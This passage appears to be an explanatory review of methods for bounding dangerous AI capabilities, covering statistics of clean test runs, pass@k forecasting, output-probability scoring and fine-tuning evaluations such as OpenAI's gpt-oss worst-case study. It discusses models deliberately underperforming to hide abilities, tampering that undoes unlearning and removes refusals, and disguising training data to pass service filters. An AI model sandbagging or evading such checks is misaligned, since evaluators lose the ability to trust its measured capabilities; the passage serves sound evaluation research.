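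Kaur concludes that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure of the model's safeguards. If the worrying hypothesis is a 1% failure rate, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is correct but less striking than it sounds, because a single failure in 520 trials also favours the lower rate when the worrying hypothesis predicts about five. For a test of this size, a clean run outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when that rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. For rarer events, the clean run quickly becomes worthless as evidence.

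Kaur also bases the number of trials on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and thinks approving an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. A clean run must then cut the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 trials if the worrying rate is 1%, about 9,200 at 0.1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean run can't halve the odds when the worrying rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur thinks that below that rate evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other evidence.

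These comparisons concern how often a model does something. Kaur agrees with the sceptics that a null result is almost no evidence that the model can't do it by any method, though a reproducible success is strong evidence that it can. An agreement about how often a model does something would therefore be much easier to verify than one about whether it can do it at all.

### Better procedures need fewer trials

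The large numbers come from passive testing, in which the tester sends fixed prompts and waits for a rare event. Kaur's formula covers any procedure once two probabilities replace the two rates. $q_1$ is the chance that the procedure brings out the ability in a model that has it, and $q_0$ is the chance that it appears to do so in a model that doesn't. If a skilled team finds the ability 90% of the time when it is there and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of 9, two by a factor of 81, and three by a factor of 729. Fixed prompts with a success rate of 0.1% need about 4,400 trials to match one failed campaign.

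Attack success alone is a poor measure of a procedure's value. If the team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of harmless ones, five failed campaigns provide less evidence that a model is harmless than one failed campaign by the team with the 10% false-alarm rate.

The unit of counting also changes from messages to trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different operator who starts again with no shared notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in their own favour by counting messages as trials.

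Certifying a model under a capability limit also requires $q_1$, which evaluators have to measure on reference models known to have the ability. Such models are easier to find than models whose full abilities are known, because one demonstration of the ability is enough to qualify. If the procedure works on 59 out of 59 independent reference models, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it works on at least 95% of models like them. However, the reference set can't include models with abilities nobody has found, so the measured $q_1$ is probably too high.

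Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, apply similar reasoning to a scale of danger. They rank tests by severity and assign each level $u$ a sensitivity $r(u)$, which measures how well the tests detect ability at that level. Tests above the model's true level $y_t$ always fail. The probability that the highest level detected is no higher than $y$ is then

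$$F(y) = \exp\left(-\int_y^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

If the sensitivity $r$ is the same at every level, the best result falls short of the truth by $1/r$ on average. A model whose true level is $3/r$ above its best result would score that low only 5% of the time, so the best result plus $3/r$ is a 95% ceiling. This is the rule of three again, with sensitivity in place of the number of trials. The $3/r$ would give an agreement the margin it needs if anyone knew $r$, but Bova and colleagues expect that $r$ will usually be difficult to measure accurately.

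### From a few attempts to many

Testers usually publish a model's average success rate across a benchmark's tasks. That average doesn't determine how often the model would succeed with more attempts. All three models in this table solve 5% of tasks on average with one attempt.

| How success varies across tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 5% chance | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
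| Most tasks are below 5% and a few well above it | 5% | 31% | 71% | 90% |
| One task in twenty always succeeds, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The middle row assumes that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.5 and 9.5. A tester who made one attempt per task could not tell the three models apart. Ten attempts per task would easily identify the third model, because it would succeed on either all ten attempts at a task or none of them.

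In practice, several groups have found that the average follows a power law as attempts increase:

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

This was a puzzle, because on any one task the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests and found the exponential pattern on each one. The power law comes from a small number of very hard tasks. Easy tasks are soon solved, and the average then depends on how many tasks have success rates close to zero. The researchers proved that the exponent $b$ depends on the shape of the distribution of success rates near zero. Their account also explains why Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception. Every harmful request succeeded against it within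 the sampling budget, so it had no very hard cases, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues used this to make forecasts. They fitted a distribution to the success rates of individual tasks, including the number of tasks with no successes, and calculated the exponent from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, their error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a straight line to the averages on a logarithmic plot.

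Some of the same researchers later found a flaw in this method too. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested forecasts against 10,000 real attempts on each of 100 to 200 problems. The straight-line method sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The 2025 distribution-fitting method consistently predicted too little success at large $k$, so a ceiling based on it could be dangerously low. They proposed fitting a beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and failures, and spending more attempts on the hardest problems. Their forecasts, for up to 1,000 attempts, were the most accurate across the models and datasets they tried.

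A beta distribution gives every task some chance of success, however small, so its forecast always approaches 100% as $k$ grows. The method can estimate how many attempts a rival would need, but it can't identify a task that the model will never solve. Kazdan and colleagues also couldn't check success rates below about 1 in 10,000, and they note that AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than they used.

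### Forecasting the most effective prompt

A rival can also vary the prompt and keep the one that works best. Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to predict events such as the worst flood in a century, deals with such extremes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, applied it to prompts.

The researchers began with the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer, which is tiny for most prompts and much larger for a few. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the probabilities for four Claude models. They mostly read these from the models' output probabilities, which requires more than query access. They then converted each probability $q$ to a score, $-\log(-\log q)$. If the upper tail of the scores has a shape called a Gumbel tail,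 the highest score among $n$ prompts rises in a straight line with $\log n$. The researchers fitted that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the settings that involved forecasting the worst prompt, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% accuracy figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were typically wrong by a factor of thousands.

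This is impressive for a forecast a hundred times beyond the data, but a ceiling based on it would need a wide margin. The test also favoured the method, because the small and large sets of prompts came from the same generator. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt their prompts to the model, though they note that real attackers may do so. Within one family of prompts, the forecast does provide some evidence about methods nobody has tried. But a new scaffold such as Project Naptime is outside the family of a tester's prompts, so the scores from those prompts can't predict what it would achieve.

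### What the calculations assume

All of these bounds assume that the trials are independent. Benchmark prompts often come from a small number of templates, so a model that fails one prompt will tend to fail others from the same template. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research. If prompts come in groups of 25 and the correlation within a group is just 0.1, a test of 1,000 prompts carries about as much information as one with 290 independent prompts. If the model succeeded on none of the 1,000, the bound on its success rate would then rise from 0.3% to about 1%.

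Published results often hide this problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared how developers report zero or near-zero scores. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's Gemini report used 5 to 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. None of these counts can go straight into the formula for independent trials. Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks. Treated as 1,200 independent trials, the result puts the success rate below 0.25%. But that bound applies only to those 40 tasks. If the tasks are treated as the sample, the model might still be able to solve up to 7% of similar ones. If a report gives "0%" without the number of trials, a reader can't calculate any bound.

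The test tasks also have to represent the ones that matter. Kaur proves that a clean run on one set of prompts places no limit on the rate of harm on another set unless something connects the two, since all the harm could come from prompts that the test almost never samples. She compared AdvBench and another benchmark with about 9,000 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. Those queries came from ordinary users, not attackers, so the benchmarks might resemble real attacks more closely. For a foreign evaluator, the relevant tasks are the rival state's own targets, which that state is unlikely to share.

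Finally, the calculations assume that a model with the ability shows it at its usual rate during the test. If a model recognises the test and decides to underperform throughout, its 58,400 failures all follow from that one decision and count as a single observation. Suppose an evaluator begins with a 50% belief that a model lacks an ability, a 45% belief that it has the ability and will show it, and a 5% belief that it has the ability and will hide it. A long enough run of failures all but rules out the second possibility. The run is equally likely under the other two, so their relative odds stay the same, and the probability of a hidden ability rises from 5% to about 9%, which more trials of the same kind can't reduce.

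## The case that seeing output probabilities tightens the ceiling

Measuring a model's success rate by counting successes takes many attempts when successes are rare. A tester who can see output probabilities can instead calculate how likely a particular answer is, even one that the model would give only once in a million attempts.

### From tokens to whole answers

At each position in a text, the model produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Services usually report the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, because computers handle them better than very small numbers. The probability that the model answers a prompt $x$ with a text $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each given everything before it:

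$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.8 after the first, the model gives that two-token answer 40% of the time. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used this product to measure how much 14 models had memorised from 200 books. The researchers ran each passage through the model once and multiplied the probabilities it gave to the passage's successive tokens, so the model didn't have to generate any text.

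Suppose a tester knows one correct answer of 200 tokens, and the model gives it with a probability of one in a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the tester needs about three million samples, or 600 million generated tokens. With access to output probabilities, the tester can instead score the answer in one pass over its 200 tokens. Scoring also distinguishes one in a million from one in a trillion, while three million samples without the answer can't. The tester can then use the exact probability to calculate pass@k for this answer at any number of attempts. At one in a million, a rival has a 0.1% chance of getting it in 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance in a million.

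Sampling settings also affect an answer's probability, and *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) explains how to account for them. Under top-40 sampling, for example, the software discards all but the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so an answer that needs the 41st becomes impossible. A rival who holds the weights can switch this off. A tester who sees the full probabilities can recalculate the answer's probability under other settings without another query, whereas a count of successes applies only to the settings used in the test.

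### One wording among many

The answer the tester knows is rarely the only correct one. If the model gives each token of a 200-token solution a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole solution is $0.9^{200}$, or about 7 in 10 billion. The model would still succeed every time if the other 10% at each step went to tokens that leave the solution correct.

The success rate on a prompt is the sum over the set $S$ of all correct answers. Any one of them, $y^*$, therefore gives only a lower bound:

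$$p(M,T,h)=\sum_{y\in S}P(y\mid x)\;\geq\;P(y^*\mid x)$$

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem for multiple-choice tests, where equally good answers such as "computer" and "PC" may split the probability between them. In longer texts, the exact wording can have a much lower probability than near-identical wordings combined. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of reproducing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* word for word, but three nearly identical versions together had a probability of 36%. In some cases the exact wording had a probability of zero, while near-identical wordings added up to more than 85%.

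For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from the original by two tokens or fewer, which is too many to score. Sampling is also slow, because a reliable estimate can take about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead adapted beam search, which extends a small number of the most probable partial texts one token at a time. They then added up the probabilities of the finished texts that were close enough to the original. This takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples, and in one example it captured 89% of the probability that 10,000 samples had found. The total is still a lower bound. The method also depends on the correct answers resembling each other, as copies of a memorised passage do, whereas two working programs that exploit the same flaw may have no lines in common.

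Google DeepMind used a similar shortcut, the "golden-solution" method, for tasks in which a model acts over many steps. It scores one known sequence of correct actions. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating*, a post on the Alignment Forum, dismissed the method as unreliable for safety decisions because its estimate may be many orders of magnitude below the true success rate. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) tested two other DeepMind methods. One splits a task into stages. The other has an expert choose the best of several continuations, then lowers the estimate to account for the help. The first underestimated success on many realistic tasks, and the second on all of them. A tester who used either estimate as a ceiling would set it too low.

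The extreme-value forecasts described earlier have the same weakness. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because that takes only a single pass through the model. They acknowledged that this probability may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions. Even a perfect forecast of it would therefore not show how likely misuse is to succeed.

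### Where the tester can list the answers

A ceiling requires the opposite information, which is how much probability the model gives to answers that are definitely wrong. If $F$ is any set of known wrong answers, then

$$p(M,T,h)\;\leq\;1-\sum_{y\in F}P(y\mid x)$$

For long answers, seeing output probabilities does tighten the ceiling, but too little to be useful. If the most probable 200-token answer has a probability of 7 in 10 billion, a million wrong answers have a combined probability of less than 0.1%, so the ceiling would still be above 99.9%.

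The bound works when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model answers a four-option question with a single letter and gives the three wrong letters a combined probability of 95%. Its success rate on that prompt is at most 5%, even if all the remaining probability goes to the correct answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple check for cases where the marking software picks the highest-scoring option instead of sampling an answer. Other wordings can't change the result as long as their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

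Numbers are slightly harder to score because some models write "23" as two tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the probability of "2" by the probability of "3" after "2". Under this method, "2" is a complete answer only if the model then stops. Otherwise the probability of "2" would include that of "20" and every other number that starts with "2".

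Models that reason before they answer weaken this ceiling considerably. The probability of a final answer $a$ is then a sum over every possible chain of reasoning $r$:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

The tester can list the four answer letters but not every chain of reasoning that leads to them, so the tester has to sample chains, which brings back the sampling error. Forbidding the model to reason would make the figure exact again, but for a much weaker method than a rival would use. A closed set of answers also gives a ceiling for only one prompt, while the capability $C_B$ is a maximum over all prompts. Few dangerous tasks are multiple-choice.

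### Estimating rare outputs without a known answer

Some researchers try to estimate the total probability of a rare kind of output without listing its members. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often a random prompt of a given type would make a particular token the top choice of a very small model, with one to four layers. They used about 4.3 billion random prompts to establish the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model.

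The better methods used importance sampling. The tester samples from an altered source that produces the rare event often, then weights each hit by its probability under the original source divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered source produces the event in 50 of 500 samples, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to produce each of those outputs, the estimate is 10% divided by 100,000, or one in a million.

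Importance sampling has to find examples of the event, so it fails when nobody can find any. Wu and Hilton's alternative fits a curve to the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and extends it to the rare event. To show why this might matter, they describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code, of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but estimating its probability is easy because the codes behave like random numbers. An estimate of this kind would come closer to a ceiling than any search could. In their experiments, though, the curve-fitting method was less accurate than importance sampling.

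Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest outputs importance sampling often returned exactly zero, while the best of the earlier curve-based methods tended to overestimate. Their own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the curve-based method could do better when underestimates counted for much more, which is the relevant standard for a ceiling. The models were still tiny, however, and both the new method and the curve-based one require access to internal activity.

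Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to full answers from models with billions of weights. They altered each model's internal states to make it less likely to refuse, sampled from the altered version, and reweighted the results to correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Such estimates are useful because testing one answer per request can miss harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token, but to 74% of them at least once when sampled 10,000 times per request.

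This is the strongest evidence that rare outputs are measurable, but the comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answer, and those matter most to a tester who wants a ceiling. The estimates also change sharply with wording. The estimate for Qwen2.5 7B was zero for one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 14% for a paraphrase that asked for ways to degrade someone because of their gender. The method needs the model's weights, although Angell and colleagues suggest that a future version might need only output probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's answer.

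*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour using only queries. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, varies them, and repeats. If each round keeps one prompt in ten, three rounds reach events with a probability of about one in a thousand. With as few as 200 queries, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long outputs. The probabilities refer to artificial prompts generated with another model, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use. The method also relies on output length increasing gradually, so the tester can tell which prompts come closest to the extreme. A hacking attempt that simply fails doesn't show how close it came, unless someone devises a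 score for partial progress.

### Services that reveal only the top tokens

A commercial service may show only the five or 20 most probable tokens at each step. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) analyzes what this hides. If the top five tokens have probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10%, 4% and 2%, the hidden tokens share the remaining 4%, and none can exceed 2%. When the service reports raw logits instead of probabilities, the tester can't calculate even the hidden tokens' total probability.

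Any probability the tester cannot see raises the ceiling. If the correct option on a multiple-choice question has a visible probability of 3% and the visible tokens cover 92%, the remaining 8% might also belong to that option, so the tester can claim only that the success rate is at most 11%. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* excludes results with less than 90% coverage from analyses that need the full distribution.

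Small hidden shares of probability also add up over long answers. *HALT* (2026), a method for detecting false statements, found that the top 20 tokens covered between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. Even if the top 20 covered 99.7% at every step, about 45% of 200-token answers would include at least one token outside the top 20. At 95%, almost all of them would.

Testers have sometimes been able to get around the limit. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) showed that if a service lets users raise the scores of chosen tokens, they can push hidden tokens into the visible list and calculate their original probabilities. Recovering the full list for a single step took about 20,000 calls, but a tester scoring a known answer needs only one token's probability per step, or about one call per token. The developer can withdraw the option, though, and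 has a commercial reason to, because full probabilities also help competitors copy a model. An agreement that relied on this access would have to require the developer to provide the full list and let testers score texts they supply.

### Which errors remain

Output probabilities address only sampling error, one of the four reasons a null result can mislead. They eliminate that error only when there is a known answer or a closed set of answers and the model does no hidden reasoning. They also make up only for a limited number of attempts at each task, so a benchmark of 41 tasks is still a small sample of tasks however precisely the tester scores each one.

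Poor elicitation remains a problem, though seeing output probabilities helps a little. Casper and colleagues list attacks guided by these probabilities among the methods this access adds. If two prompts both fail, the tester can see which one makes a correct answer more likely and refine that one. This speeds up the search for good prompts, but it does not show how well the best prompt would work, and it cannot change the model itself as fine-tuning can.

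Seeing output probabilities also doesn't rule out deliberate concealment. A model that underperforms on purpose gives low probabilities to correct answers, and the tester measures those low probabilities exactly. On a multiple-choice test, a crude attempt might be detectable because a model that avoids the right option would score below chance, but a more careful model would score at chance.

The tester may also have the wrong model, and with a remote service the developer controls the reported probabilities as well as the answers. The tester can check the probabilities reported for common tokens against how often those tokens appear in samples, but checking a reported one-in-a-million probability would take millions of samples.

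## The case that fine-tuning and weight access give a usable ceiling

With queries and output probabilities, an evaluator can only test the model as the developer supplied it. An evaluator who can train the model further can find out how good it becomes at a task when competent people try hard to improve it. If a serious training effort stops producing gains, others with similar means probably won't get much further. Several researchers think this is the best kind of ceiling available.

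Casper and colleagues made the general argument in 2024. Besides describing the limits of queries, they pointed out that developers tend to suppress harmful abilities instead of removing them, and that training on a few examples can bring those abilities back. They also recommended attacks on a model's internal states, which ordinary users can't carry out. Some failures are easier to trigger with these attacks than through text, so withstanding them is stronger grounds for confidence in a model. They concluded that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used.

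### What training finds that prompts miss

The best direct comparison comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight "unlearning" methods to make copies of Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the model's weights or internal activity. The table shows scores for the original model and four of the altered copies on a multiple-choice biology test where guessing gives 25%.

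| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who could only query the second model would have seen 28% at best and might have concluded that the model knew almost nothing. Fine-tuning undid the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps, and it generally recovered more than the strongest prompt attack. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using fine-tuning results as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve. Structural engineers similarly design buildings for several times the expected load.

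Two rows of the table show the limits of this rule. On the original model, which had nothing to recover, a prompt attack beat every kind of tampering, so a tester should run both and keep the higher score. The low score in the last row came from a damaged model. Its conversational ability had fallen from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10, and it struggled to write fluently.

### A fine-tuning test, step by step

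The evaluator first chooses a task and sets aside some "held-out" examples that are never used in training, so that memorised answers can't raise the score.

Evaluators can train the model with demonstrations, which are worked solutions it learns to imitate, or with a reward, which is an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded. In reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Demonstrations work even when the model can't yet do the task, but it will usually learn to perform about as well as the people who wrote them. Rewards can take it beyond that level. Evaluators normally also train the model to stop refusing requests.

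The evaluators then train the model and check its score at intervals until it stops rising. A single plateau may only show that one resource has run out, so they repeat the run with more and less computing power, more and fewer examples, and different training methods. In a hypothetical test of hacking ability, the results might look like this.

| Spending on computing | Score with half the examples | Score with all the examples |
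|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 31% | 34% |
| $100,000 | 36% | 41% |
| $300,000 | 38% | 44% |
| $1 million | 38% | 45% |

With all the examples, each increase in spending adds less than the one before (7 points, then 3, then 1), so more computing power probably wouldn't help much. But at $1 million, doubling the number of examples added 7 points, so a rival with twice the full set might reach 50% or more. With 200 held-out programs, the sampling error on a score of 45% is about 7 points in either direction, and the final one-point gain amounts to two programs.

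If $s^*$ is the plateau and $m$ is a margin for sampling error and small differences in method, the evaluator can claim that

$$p(M,T,h)\;\leq\; s^*+m$$

for every method $h$ open to a user with no more data, skill and computing power than the evaluator. The reason to believe this about methods nobody ran is that training adjusts the model directly towards success, so it depends less on someone thinking of the right words. It remains an inference from experience, not a proof. A rival might think of a better training method, and a model trained to hide an ability might not respond to training normally.

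The claim also fails if the rival has more of any one resource than the evaluators. Evaluators can measure computing power in dollars and data in examples, but they have no such unit for skill. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could in principle rule out misuse if the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. Fine-tuning can give evaluators that advantage over users who can only query the model. The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

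### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

The fullest published test of this kind was done on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Before gpt-oss was released, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

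*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which few outsiders could match. An extra round of training that rewarded compliance cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's general ability.

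For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned. The training data combined public and private biology question sets with OpenAI's existing data for web research. In early results, the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had another of its models, o3, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. It then compared the trained model with human experts and with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests.

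| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | above | below |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | below | one point above |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | below | below |
| Errors in unpublished procedures supplied by scientists | 36.4% | below | below |

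The model improved substantially on many biology tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It was usually the strongest open-weight model on OpenAI's tests too, but DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking came close on most of them. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned those competitors, so they probably underestimated their abilities.

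For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. The model had a command line and a web browser that blocked sites with solutions. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, and training improved the score on them by less than the margin of error. The fine-tuned model finished three points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It never tried the browser on 74% of attempts, and browsing helped on only 4%. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. Imitation training and methods for choosing among several candidate actions added no more than four points.

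Every model scored zero without help on five simulated computer networks. (Wallace and colleagues imply that hints produced some successes, while the model card reports none.) The model card gives 30 attempts per evaluation and scores models by whether at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If each network got 30 attempts, the formula for clean runs allows a 12-attempt success rate of up to 70% on any one of them. The test was too small to provide a ceiling by itself, although a rate that high is hard to believe when every model failed on all five networks.

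Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results on the professional challenges and estimated that 367 attempts at each would raise the success rate to 75%. They thought that needing so many attempts might deter someone trying to attack a live system unnoticed, but not a well-resourced group searching published code for flaws. A state could easily make that many attempts, so if the estimate is right, the ceiling for a state on these tasks is at least 75%.

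### What the gpt-oss test supports

OpenAI's conclusion is based on a comparison with o3, so it does not depend on a plateau. The company reasoned that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level in biology or hacking.

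The comparison is cautious in one respect, because it uses a specially trained gpt-oss and an o3 without that training. The conclusion also depends on the earlier judgement of o3. If testers had underestimated o3, a model weaker than o3 could still be dangerous.

The researchers list several reasons why a better-equipped attacker might do better. Their training sets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had removed from the training data. Leaving that text out may not matter much, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same reduction. OpenAI described its biology tests as an attempt to find the upper bound, but wrote that its results on the hacking challenges were probably lower bounds.

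Outside reviewers examined the method before release and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The changes included more training data on faulty procedures and a stronger scaffold for some hacking tests, but OpenAI declined to apply the better scaffolding to every evaluation. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 of the recommendations and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent ones. The sixth was a request for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but didn't disclose them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, and could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR noted that its review did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that retrained the model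 extensively and published the result.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* was a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, but no study from that year appears to have repeated or disputed its test. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

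The test therefore gives a reasonable estimate of what a well-funded private group could have done with gpt-oss in biology in 2025, but not a ceiling on what a state that can build such models itself could do, and a capability-limit agreement would be about such states.

### A fine-tuning service or the weights themselves

OpenAI could run its study because it owned the model. A foreign evaluator might have access only to a fine-tuning service, in which the evaluator uploads training examples and the developer trains the model on its own computers.

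Evaluators can learn a lot from a developer's fine-tuning service, even without access to the weights. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which ten training examples were enough to break the safety training of GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model. But the developer controls the process and can restrict it in ways the evaluator may not notice.

| | Fine-tuning service | Weights |
|---|---|---|
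| Training data | The developer sees it and may filter it | Private to the evaluator |
| Training method | Only what the service offers | Any |
| Amount of training | The developer may cap it | Limited by the evaluator's budget |
| Test attempts | The developer may limit them | Limited by the evaluator's budget |
| Object tested | The developer can change it between tests | A fixed set of files |

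Filtering matters most when the task is dangerous, because a responsible developer has good reason to reject examples of working cyberattacks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe detecting disguised harmful training data as an open problem for fine-tuning services. An evaluator could disguise the examples to get past a filter, but if training then failed, the only reason might be that the disguise had spoiled them. Training the model on a harmless skill would show that the service works, but not that it treats dangerous examples the same way.

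The most useful training examples for an evaluator from a rival state may be secret flaws that its own government has found, and uploading those examples would reveal the flaws to the other side. An agreement that relied on a fine-tuning service would therefore have to guarantee unfiltered training and keep the developer from reading the data.

An evaluator with the weights can even delete parts of the network or merge it with other models. Because the files don't change, evaluators can repeat the test when someone invents a better method, and both governments can compute a digital fingerprint of the files to confirm they are testing the same ones.

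An evaluator with access to the weights also needs the skill to use them. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning needs carefully chosen settings, which developers often find only after weeks or months of testing. An evaluator without those settings may reach a plateau too early and report a ceiling that is too low. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that testing every training method and setting would cost too much, and that no existing toolkit covers the full range of ways to tamper with a model.

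A developer that refuses to hand over weights could still let inspectors work on its premises. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or more inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Inspectors who could run any training method on the real model, using the developer's code, would learn more than outsiders who had only the weights. The inspectors would need their own way to confirm that the computers ran what they asked for.

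### Skills for which nobody has examples

Barnett and Thiergart object that fine-tuning works only where people can supply training data. Evaluators can train a model on known software flaws, but it might also be able to find a kind of flaw that no human has discovered, and evaluators would have no examples of that kind to train it on.

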